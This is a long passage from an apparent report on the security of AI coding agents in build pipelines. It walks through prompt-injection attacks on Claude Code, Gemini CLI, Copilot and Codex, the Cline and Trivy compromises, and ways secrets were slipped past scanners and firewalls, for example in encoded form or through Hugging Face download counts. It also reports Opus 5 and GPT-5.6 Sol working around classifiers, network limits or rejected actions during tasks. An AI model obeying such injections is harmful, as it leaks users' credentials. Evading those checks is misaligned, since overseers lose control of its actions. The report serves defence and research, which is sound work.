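Agents also save credentials where their owners may not expect them. When Claude Code asks to run a command and the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it stores the whole command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, the security firm Apiiro found 104,185 of these files in public repositories, containing 2,539 secrets, including the owner password of a medical-records database.

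Claude Code sets Git on the developer's machine to ignore the file, but that setting isn't copied to other machines with the project. Only about 2% of the repositories leaked anything, but those secrets could be found by searching GitHub, without attacking the agent. In 539 repositories, Claude had co-authored the change that exposed a secret.

### Why a build pipeline is the worst place for an injected agent

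GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, starts a temporary machine called a runner when a chosen event happens in a repository, such as a new issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Microsoft (2026) explains that the runner may hold a GitHub token, cloud credentials, keys for outside services and tokens for publishing packages. Runners used to follow steps fixed in advance, such as running tests. Many projects now also use them to run a coding agent that sorts bug reports or reviews pull requests.

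An attacker targeting an agent on a laptop has to wait for a developer to open a malicious project or page, but can often start an agent in a public repository's build pipeline by opening an issue. The file that lists the agent's tools and permissions is also public, so the attacker can tailor the issue to what the agent is able to do. Nobody sees an approval prompt, and the maintainers may not read the exchange until the next morning. If the pipeline job can reach a publishing token, the attack can spread to everyone who uses the software.

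Microsoft has seen people try such attacks. In a copy of a large documentation project, someone filed a feature request for "diagnostic telemetry" that gave the agent precise steps. The agent opened a pull request that added an invisible image to a page. If a maintainer had accepted the pull request, the page would have run code in visitors' browsers and stolen their login sessions. Microsoft believes the person was testing payloads on the copy before using or reporting them.

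Claude Code Action, Anthropic's integration with GitHub Actions, had a flaw that could have affected every project using it. As RyotaK (2026) explains in *Poisoning Claude Code*, the action's default token could change a repository's code, issues and build jobs. Anthropic therefore meant to let only people with write access start the agent, but its check also accepted any GitHub App, a kind of automated account that anyone can create.

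RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, used such an account to open an issue that looked like an error message. Claude mistook the message for a real failure to read the issue and tried to recover by running commands suggested in the text. Those commands exposed the credentials the job uses to authenticate to other services. An attacker could exchange them for a token with write access to the repository. A similar job ran in Claude Code Action's own repository, so an attacker could have changed the action itself and reached the projects that depend on it.

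Anthropic fixed the check in January 2026, four days after the report. Other problems took until April to fix, including an official example that many projects had copied and that let anyone start the agent. By June, RyotaK had reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

### "Comment and Control"

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that he and two Johns Hopkins University researchers had developed against three vendors' agents. He called it Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct malware. The attack needs no such server, because the instructions and the stolen credentials both travel through GitHub.

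Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review put each pull request's title into the model's prompt. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how Guan wrote commands into a title, and the agent ran them and posted the job's keys in a comment as security findings. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own key in an issue thread. GitHub's Copilot Agent started only when someone assigned it an issue, but that person could not see the injected instructions, which were in a hidden comment.

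Copilot had three further protections, and Guan got past all of them. GitHub removed secrets from the environment of any command the agent ran, but the command could still read them from the program that started it. A scanner looked for keys in the output but didn't recognise encoded ones. A firewall limited network connections but allowed the agent to upload code to GitHub, so Guan sent the keys out that way.

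Google, GitHub and Anthropic all confirmed the findings. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Google paid $1,337, GitHub $500 and Anthropic $100, although Anthropic had rated its flaw critical, with a score of 9.4. Anthropic then blocked one command used in the attack. Google added warnings to the model's instructions, and GitHub called the problem a known limitation of its architecture.

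Guan argues that these changes don't fix the underlying cause, because the agent still reads strangers' text on a machine where it has access to powerful tools and secrets. He thinks the attack on Claude would still work with different wording, but he did not try to fully bypass the fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number.

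### Novee's attacks on the vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of the security firm Novee tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own GitHub repositories with default settings, so the vendors couldn't blame a customer's configuration. He presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

Claude Code took three rounds, which Witts (2026) describes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*:

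1. Claude Code had 23 checks for dangerous commands. They treated one Git option as harmless text, but Git interpreted it as the location of a program to run. An attacker could use this to run any code on the runner. Anthropic responded by removing the agent's access to the terminal.
2. Meged then got secrets out through commands that only read information, which Claude Code approved automatically. Anthropic patched this too.
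3. Finally, he had the agent encode a secret in its requests to a repository he controlled on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He could read the secret from the site's public download counts.

According to Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, Anthropic released several patches before it assigned CVE-2026-54316.

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged says he learned from each patch where to look next. He doesn't think the fixes were careless, since each one closed the hole he had reported, and he says Anthropic was right to pay him for every round. But he objects that paying for bypasses one at a time lets a vendor consider each matter closed while the underlying weakness remains.

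Meged ran Gemini CLI with the settings Google recommends for jobs that read untrusted text. The tool didn't enforce one of the restrictions when a command ran. It also removed secrets from the command's environment but left them readable in the parent program, the same gap Guan had found in Copilot. Google published the finding in an advisory with the maximum severity score of 10.0 and changed how the tool decides what to trust when it runs unattended.

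Microsoft had found a related gap in Claude Code that April. Commands ran in a sandbox without the secrets, but the file-reading tool ran inside the main program and could open a system file that listed them. Microsoft's test prompt presented the task as a compliance review and had Claude alter the key slightly, so that neither the model nor GitHub's scanner treated it as a secret. Anthropic blocked access to such files within a week. In all three products, protecting the commands wasn't enough because the program that started them still held the secrets.

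The Codex flaw was in a job that looked for duplicate issues. The job ran the agent twice in the same folder, with more privileges the second time. During the first run, a malicious issue could get the agent to write an AGENTS.md file, which the second run then loaded as trusted instructions. OpenAI moved the two runs into separate jobs and documented the file as untrusted input.

Meged attributes all three cases to one part of the harness labeling something safe and a later part relying on that label where it no longer applies. For example, a command that only reads a file is safe if the result stays on the runner, but not if the agent posts the result in a public thread. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, which may be exposed. Novee demonstrated the attacks itself and did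 not report criminals using them.

### The Cline compromise

An attack on Cline, another coding agent, did reach users in February 2026. Cline is open source and runs in code editors and the terminal. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a Claude agent to sort new issues. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that the agent had broad privileges and that anyone with a GitHub account could inject instructions into it.

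An attacker who controlled the agent that sorted bug reports could reach Cline's publishing tokens through a cache, where GitHub keeps files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. The attacker could put altered files in the cache, wait for the jobs that published Cline's nightly test versions to load them, and then steal those jobs' tokens. These tokens had the same access as the ones for normal releases, so a flaw in the sorting agent could have put malware on the machines of millions of developers.

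Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January. By his account, he tried three more times to reach the company and got no reply, so he published on 9 February. But *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the attack, found that someone had already discovered his public test of the method and used it to steal Cline's secrets.

Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's post, but Khan says the flaw was open only until 9 February. The attacker probably stole the token before the flaw was closed, and the token still worked on 17 February. If so, removing the vulnerable job was not enough, and Cline also had to cancel every token the job could have exposed.

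At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time that day, the attacker published version 2.3.0 of Cline's terminal tool on npm. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version and revoked the token about eight hours later. The security firm StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, but that isn't necessarily the number of affected developers.

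StepSecurity points out that an automated pipeline normally published Cline, with a signed record linking each package to its source code. A user account published version 2.3.0 by hand and without that record, both signs that something was wrong. A developer's software could have checked for the record before installing the update.

Cline says the attacker delivered no malicious code and that its editor extensions were never affected. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service. OSV, a public vulnerability database, still lists the package as malicious in *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), because nobody who updated Cline had agreed to install a second agent. The impact was low largely because of the program the attacker chose. The attacker could have used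 the same token to deliver software that steals passwords, as in the attack on Nx.

### hackerbot-claw

Ten days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began a 37-hour campaign of attacks on six open-source projects. The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" and claimed to run on Claude Opus 4.5. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, found that most of the attacks exploited build jobs that ran code from a stranger's pull request while holding the project's credentials, and didn't involve deceiving an agent.

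The worst damage was to Trivy, the security scanner that TeamPCP also tampered with in March. One of its build jobs loaded a step from the folder containing the code submitted in a pull request, so it ran the attacker's version of that step. This happened despite a comment in the build file stating that the job never executed code from pull requests. The job also had a token for all of Aqua Security, the organisation behind Trivy, instead of one limited to the task.

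In under 45 minutes, the attacker changed Trivy's main code branch, deleted 97 releases and made the repository private. The attacker also obtained tokens for publishing editor extensions and used them to release the extension that started developers' own coding agents with permission checks turned off.

One version of the extension told the agents that they were conducting a compliance investigation and had a legal duty to send out the credentials they found. The next version told them to save the results in a new repository under the developer's own GitHub account. Cohen found no such public repositories, so this version may not have collected anything.

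About 90 minutes after the attack on Trivy, the attacker targeted ambient-code/platform, a project that used Claude Code to review pull requests. The attacker submitted a pull request that replaced the contents of CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file for the agent, with instructions to deface the README, commit unauthorised changes and post a fake approval. Claude Code detected the injection within 82 seconds, refused to follow the instructions and posted a security alert. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again, calling the instructions a "consistency policy", and Claude Code detected that attempt too.

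Cohen says this was the only defence in the campaign that stopped an attack in progress. It is evidence that a model's resistance can protect a project, but it covers only two attempts by one attacker, and both openly told the agent to do things that had no place in a code review. The agent that sorted Cline's issues also ran on Claude, and in January RyotaK had deceived Claude with text that looked like an ordinary error. A project can't assume that the model will recognise the next attempt.

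The account's claim to be autonomous is doubtful. The account made its first change 11 seconds after copying a repository, which suggests that much of the work was automatic. But someone had started its automated jobs by hand ten times, and the choice of targets suggested human judgment. Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and the strategy, while a language model wrote the attack code and submitted the pull requests.

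### When the credential is the weak point

One way to protect credentials is to keep them out of the agent's environment. Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a small virtual machine and keeps the real keys outside it. When the agent contacts a service such as GitHub, a separate program on the developer's computer adds the key to the request. An attacker who takes over the agent should then find no keys there to steal.

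Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs found a way to get the keys anyway (CVE-2026-136998). Developers can install third-party agent kits and approve where the sandbox may send each credential. PCQuest reports that a kit could later change and redirect a credential without a new approval. The attacker didn't need to escape from the virtual machine, because the trusted program outside it sent the key. This resembles the trust dialogs that stay accepted after a project's settings change, although here the weakness was in software designed to protect credentials.

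The flaw affected connections to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test Anthropic key, and the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026 by enforcing the approved addresses.

In a laboratory test that same month, the security firm Darktrace showed that an attacker could use a stolen Claude API key to control Claude Code remotely, without exploiting any flaw in Anthropic's platform. The test assumed that the attacker had already broken into a developer's computer and found the key there. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* reports that the researchers did this through memory stores, which let agents keep notes between sessions.

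The researchers created a store with one file for jobs and another for results. They set the computer to keep starting Claude Code with its permission checks turned off. Each time, the agent read a job in plain English, worked out the commands, ran them and recorded the results. It needed nine jobs to steal a 1 GB file from a simulated company network. The agent mapped the network, found a password on an open file server, and tried it on 190 possible usernames until one worked. With that account, it downloaded the file and uploaded it to Anthropic's file storage, where the researchers could collect it.

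All the instructions and stolen data passed through the Anthropic address that Claude Code normally uses to reach its model, so blocking unfamiliar servers would not have stopped the theft. Blocking Anthropic's address would have disabled the agent for a company's own developers. Darktrace suggests looking for unusual commands or an unusual amount of data going to Anthropic.

The attacker in this test had already taken over a computer, so the technique mainly helps an attacker stay hidden and hand the work to a model. Darktrace has not seen anyone use it in a real attack. A standard API key gives access to memory stores, but the credentials Claude issues when a user logs in through OAuth, a common sign-in system, do not. A thief who found only OAuth credentials could not have set up this channel.

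## Technical defences and how well they hold

Vendors protect coding agents from hostile text in four main ways. They train the model to ignore injected instructions. They add classifiers, separate models that screen what the agent reads or is about to do. They can design the agent so that untrusted text never chooses its actions, and they can isolate it so that an attacker who takes it over gains little. Training and classifiers make a successful attack less likely. A good design or strong isolation should hold even when an attack deceives the model, but both restrict what the agent can do for its user.

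### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Researchers often test their proposed defences on a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

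The automated attacks worked in a loop, proposing several hostile texts, scoring how close each came to the goal, and using the best ones to produce the next batch. One version also used the scores to train the attacking model through reinforcement learning, and another used a language model to rewrite the most promising texts. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

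The table shows the best automated result against each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
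| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scan text for attacks | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Scans text for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 95% |

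RPO and Circuit Breakers protect mainly against jailbreaks, while the other defences protect mainly against prompt injection. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the table doesn't rank them.

Attackers who know how a defence works can adapt to it, as tests of MELON show. MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarise the material it has read. If the agent takes the same action as before, the material probably caused it. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this check. The rate rose to 95% when an attacker who knew the design added a note telling any system summarising the text to skip the attacker's instructions.

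Many of the successful attack texts contained no obviously harmful instruction. One got past the Protect AI scanner by claiming that company policy required the agent to delete a certain file to log a calendar change. A scanner can't reliably block such text without also blocking many honest instructions.

In a selected group of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A defence that withstands an automated attacker may therefore still fail against a determined person.

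Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions. The search program could see each scanner's confidence score and had no limit on computing power. The researchers said they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Someone attacking a commercial coding agent usually gets less feedback, so 90% is not the failure rate of such products.

The review by Maloyan and Namiot reports different figures for this study, 78% for Model Armor and 89% for PIGuard, and lists two programs that are not among the 12. The average of about 86% from its table is therefore unreliable, although scanners do little better in the original results.

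### Training the model to resist injection

Developers can train a model to continue with the user's task when it reads material containing hostile instructions. The user gets no extra prompts and loses no features. But training only makes this behaviour more likely. The software doesn't enforce it, and it may not extend to attacks unlike those in the training.

MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2%, but the rate in the retest was 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed against new ones. Training gave meaningful protection only when it kept generating new attacks against the model as the model improved, and then only against those kinds of attack.

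OpenAI now uses an approach closer to this. It trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against versions of itself or an opponent that also improves. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in files, web pages or tool results worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the rate for Astra, Sol's successor, at 0.21%, about 18 times lower. However, GPT-Red was used to train Astra as well as test it, so the result partly measures resistance to an attacker Astra had trained against.

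Gray Swan, an outside security firm, collects attacks from public competitions and replays them against new models. The next table compares its results with the vendors' own tests, including those in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 figures are for the model with extended thinking and without extra safeguards.

| Model and test | Could the attacker adapt? | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
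|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | Yes, but on earlier models in the same 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5, computer use | Yes, directly on the 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Opus 5, browser | Yes, in an internal test with attacks by professional testers | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios |
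| Opus 5, Gray Swan | No, 1,130 fixed attacks | 15 | 2.0% chance of at least one success |
| Astra, GPT-Red | Automated attacker | Average for single attempts | 0.21% of attempts |
| Astra, Gray Swan | No, 1,810 fixed attacks | 15 per scenario | 8.5% chance of at least one success |

The Gray Swan rows are better evidence of each vendor's progress than of how the vendors compare. Both cards show a large improvement over the vendor's previous model on the same test. The rows don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on the set in Anthropic's card and 27.0% on the larger set in OpenAI's, so the two tests probably differ in difficulty. Each company also chose which safeguards to leave on.

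Google's public account of its own training is older. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduced a white paper on how the company had strengthened Gemini 2.5, so it provides little information about Google's current models. Anthropic tested Gemini 3.1 Pro against the Gray Swan attacks, but warned that the result isn't comparable because people had developed some of those attacks against that model.

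A model's resistance to attack can also vary greatly with the kind of work. Against Claude Mythos 5, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in coding but 29.7% succeeded in a browser. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a coding test in February 2026, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. A low success rate for attacks in coding therefore doesn't show that an agent is equally resistant when it uses its built-in browser.

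The coding rate for Opus 5 is also limited because it comes from an automated attacker. In July, Anthropic was still setting up the programme for outsiders to attack the model directly.

### Small rates and repeated attempts

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

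1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This helps explain why PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* treats a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

However, published results show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's failure rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares these and other measurements with the formula's predictions from the success rate of a single attempt. For Opus 5, that rate is the average over all attempts.

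| Model and test | Single attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The measured rates are lower mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks always succeed in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 10%, but even after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has broken only one in ten. Successful attacks on Opus 5 in the coding test were similarly concentrated. About 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, all in 13 scenarios, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 27.

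An attacker who studies each failure can make the next attempt more likely to succeed, so the success rate of a single attempt may understate the danger. But a vendor or maintainer who notices repeated attempts can block the account behind them.

An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. If 100 developers ask their agents to follow the same poisoned README, the attacker gets 100 attempts for the work of one. Many of those agents run the same model, so the attempts will often fail together, but a text that works may work on a large share of the agents at once.

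### Classifiers that screen inputs and actions

Anthropic pairs the classifier in auto mode with probes, which inspect what the agent's tools return and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. An attacker therefore has to get hostile text past the probes, get the model to follow it, and then get the harmful action past the classifier.

In the coding test, probes reduced the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. For Mythos 5, the rate barely changed, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

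The full combination did best in the browser test. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time, and auto mode reduced this to 0.08%. Against Opus 5 in auto mode, none of 1,290 attempts succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls this a big deal. The result is strong, but it applies only to Anthropic's own software with auto mode on, because attacks on the model alone succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Even if the attempts had been independent, an attack with a true success rate of 0.23% would fail 1,290 times in a row about one time in twenty.

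Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. That is plausible when a text openly orders the agent to steal a file, but less convincing when both the text and the action look like part of the job, as they did when auto mode allowed the program planted in the geopy library.

Scanners from other companies did worse in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, the scanner that missed all the forged data, detected only 326 of 935 ordinary injections. AlignmentCheck, which compares an agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of 108 attacks that used forged data and referred the other 14 to a human. It identified the real problem in only one of those 14, and its explanations for the other 13 would have misdirected the reviewer.

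Classifiers also take extra computing time and sometimes block legitimate work. Nasr and colleagues found that scanners raised more false alarms than the other defences they tested. They still consider scanners useful because these tools are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

A defence's strength also depends on how the agent responds to being blocked. OpenAI tested how its models respond when Codex's auto-review rejects an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of trials, mostly by repeating a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured setup, while Astra never tried to get around it. In a related test, the agent met a warning or an access error and could look for another way to finish the task. Sol did so in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. A persistent model may carry on if software only tells it to stop, so the harness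 also has to block workarounds.

### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

Another approach is to assume that hostile text will sometimes deceive a model and to prevent that model from choosing any actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a written plan line by line.

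Suppose a developer asks an agent to find the version number in a bug report and email it to the project lead. A system like CaMeL would handle the request as follows.

1. The main model receives the user's request but not the bug report. It writes a plan as a short program: fetch the report, extract the version number, look up the lead's address and send the message.
2. The interpreter fetches the report, stores it, and attaches a label saying that a stranger wrote it.
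3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the report and returns the version number. It can't use any tools. If the report orders the agent to delete a repository, the quarantined model has no means of doing so, and the main model never sees the order.
4. The interpreter gives the version number the same label as the report, because the number came from there.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow a stranger's text in the body of an email but not in the address field.

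The bug report can still supply a false version number, but it can't add a step to the plan. The interpreter applies the same rules to every report, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

According to Maloyan and Namiot, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, with provable security. "Provable" means that a forbidden action can't happen if the policy is right and the interpreter works correctly. Choi and colleagues showed that both conditions matter by attacking CaMeL with forged data.

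With two models but no policy, 25.0% of the attacks succeeded, because forged data led the quarantined model to return the wrong values. Adding a policy reduced the rate only to 23.1%. The researchers found a bug in the software that removed the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value, so the policy no longer treated the value as a stranger's. They reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

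Only CaMeL's strict setting stopped all the attacks. It also tracks implicit flows, in which data influences an action without appearing in it. For example, if a plan sends an email only when a bug report contains the word "urgent", the bug report's author controls whether the email goes out, even if it includes none of their text. Tracking this influence also blocks many legitimate actions, so the agent completed fewer than half as many normal tasks as it did without the defence.

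The loss would probably be larger in programming, although Choi and colleagues did not test this. An agent fixing a failing test can't plan every step in advance, because which file it should open depends on the error message. A policy that kept strangers' text from influencing commands would also block most of the work in a downloaded project.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies another weakness in CaMeL's plans, which are written in a restricted version of Python. This version still has features that make it hard to predict how data will move through a program. The article recommends a simpler language built for security, with plain conditions and loops that have a fixed limit.

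Other designs give up some protection to keep the agent useful. Progent checks each action against a written policy. In the tests with forged data, it let 22.2% of attacks through, while the agent still completed 81.4% of its tasks. IsolateGPT separates planning from execution but lets the executing part pass on whatever it reads, and 40.7% of attacks succeeded. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks the flow of information, and PYMNTS says it is meant to prevent indirect injection deterministically, by fixed rules instead of a model's judgment.

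### Sandboxes, network allowlists and limited credentials

Isolation limits the damage an attack can do by keeping files, networks and credentials out of the agent's reach. It isn't designed to detect the attack or stop it from changing the agent's plan. The sandboxes of several products have had serious flaws.

Isolation also helps when nobody is attacking, because it can block actions that a model takes against its instructions. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5 and found that in less than 0.01% of responses, the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a task. In one case, Opus 5 used a terminal command to open a website even though its instructions prohibited this. In another, an earlier version tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, using a trick similar to one that had worked for a different model. The attempt failed because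 this sandbox didn't have the necessary flaw.

Some tools use an allowlist, which names the commands an agent may run and blocks all others. This works only if the restriction applies to every way of running a command. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Cursor before version 2.3 (CVE-2026-22708) in which commands built into the shell bypassed the allowlist, even when it was empty.

A network allowlist limits an agent to listed sites, such as a package registry or the company's code host. A program outside the agent's control refuses all other connections. This stops the simplest kind of theft, in which the agent sends a stolen key to the attacker's own server. But it also stops the agent from reading documentation or installing packages from an unlisted site until someone adds that site to the list.

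A list of allowed sites controls where the agent can send data, but not whose account receives it. If the list includes a site where anyone can store or publish data, an attacker can collect stolen data there, as researchers did with GitHub and Hugging Face in their attacks on build pipelines. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in an ordinary-looking message. A company can reduce this risk by giving the agent a separate copy of a package registry that allows downloads but not uploads. It can also place a filter between the agent and its code host that allows access only to the company's repositories.

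Credentials also need limits, because an agent can misuse any key it holds on a site it is allowed to contact. A credential should permit only what the job requires, such as reading one repository, and expire soon after the job ends. A narrower token would have limited the damage in the attack on Trivy. In the Cline attack, a token that lasted an hour would have expired before the malicious release.

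A short-lived credential doesn't help if the agent uses it for the attacker right away. A job that publishes software also needs permission to publish, even if only briefly. The maintainers can move publishing to a separate job that involves no agent and loads nothing an agent's job has saved. This requires more setup, and a person or a fixed program has to pass the finished work from one job to the other.

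Limits like these are easier to apply in a build pipeline than on a laptop, where the developer's long-lived keys are already on the disk. A developer can run the agent in a virtual machine that contains only the project. The agent can then edit and test the code, but the developer has to publish or deploy it themselves.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta proposed a simple way to decide how much isolation an agent needs, which it called the Agents Rule of Two. Until researchers can detect prompt injection reliably, Meta said, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

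- it processes text from untrusted sources;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If a task requires all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule extends Simon Willison's three conditions for data theft, the last of which covers only sending data out, to include harmful changes.

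A coding agent can follow the rule in several ways. It can review a stranger's changes to a private project if it can't write anything or use the network. It can build and run a stranger's project in an empty virtual machine without credentials. It can also edit and publish a company's own code if it reads nothing from outside. Working on a failing test in a downloaded project breaks the rule when the agent runs with the developer's ordinary permissions.

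Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Meta replaced the label with "lower risk". A member of the team explained that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to them could only change things of little importance. This answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because someone has to decide which systems matter.

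Human approval is also a weak fallback. Most of Anthropic's hired testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A vendor could satisfy the rule by adding an approval prompt to an agent that has all three properties, but this might not make users much safer.

The rule is also applied per session, but files can outlast a session. In the Codex job that looked for duplicate issues, the first run could leave an instruction file for the second. Each run might have seemed acceptable on its own. To follow the rule across both, the harness would have to delete the first run's files or keep treating them as untrusted in the second.

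## What a secure release would require

Google launched its Antigravity coding tool on 18 November 2025. The next day, the security firm Mindgard found and reported a way for a malicious project to install a lasting backdoor. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) describes a project with two files: a settings file containing the attacker's command, and a rule file telling the agent to copy those settings into Antigravity's global configuration folder. Antigravity read the rule file with every message, so any message from the user triggered the copying. After that, Antigravity ran the command every time it started, whether or not the user opened a project, and reinstalling the program didn't stop it.

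Mindgard's attack on Antigravity worked despite settings that should have stopped it. Mindgard ran it in the most restrictive of the four modes, with automatic terminal commands turned off and the agent barred from files outside the project. The user saw no request for approval. Antigravity's standing instructions made the attack easier by telling the model to follow user-defined rules "WITHOUT ANY EXCEPTION".

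Google closed the report after two days as intended behaviour, saying it already knew about the issue. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November, Google widened the wording of its public list of known issues without telling Mindgard, which published its findings that day. Google then passed the report to the product team, adding that the flaw seemed too minor for a reward. Mindgard's account, last updated on 8 December, gives no date for a fix.

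Mindgard argues that this isn't prompt injection, because Antigravity treats a project's rules as trusted instructions by design. That distinction is weak when a stranger wrote the rules. Its better argument is that it reported the kind of case Google had asked for. Google's list covered code execution when the agent could decide for itself which terminal commands to run, and Google asked researchers to report any case where that setting was off.

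Other researchers found more problems that week. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, describes an attack in which the firm PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page disguised as a programming guide. The agent collected credentials and code from the project and sent them out through its browser. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* lists five flaws, including some that its author had reported to the makers of Windsurf in May 2025. Antigravity inherited those flaws from Windsurf's code, which Google had since licensed for about $2.4 billion.

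### What CISA means by "secure by design"

The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in twelve other countries. The guidance, updated in October 2023, calls a product secure by design if its maker builds it to reasonably protect against attackers who want access to devices, data and connected systems. This includes being secure by default, meaning the product resists common attacks as delivered, without extra setup or charges.

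The guide sets out three principles. Software makers should take responsibility for how secure their customers are, be unusually open about flaws and how they handle them, and put a senior executive in charge of the effort. It says all three apply to AI systems, although some practices may need changes.

CISA accepts that products built this way will still have vulnerabilities, but says that a few root causes account for many of them. It complains that vendors often fix one instance of a mistake and leave similar ones elsewhere in the same product.

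The guide is advice, and it predates most coding agents that act by themselves. Applying it to them takes some interpretation.

### What the vendor of a coding agent would have to do

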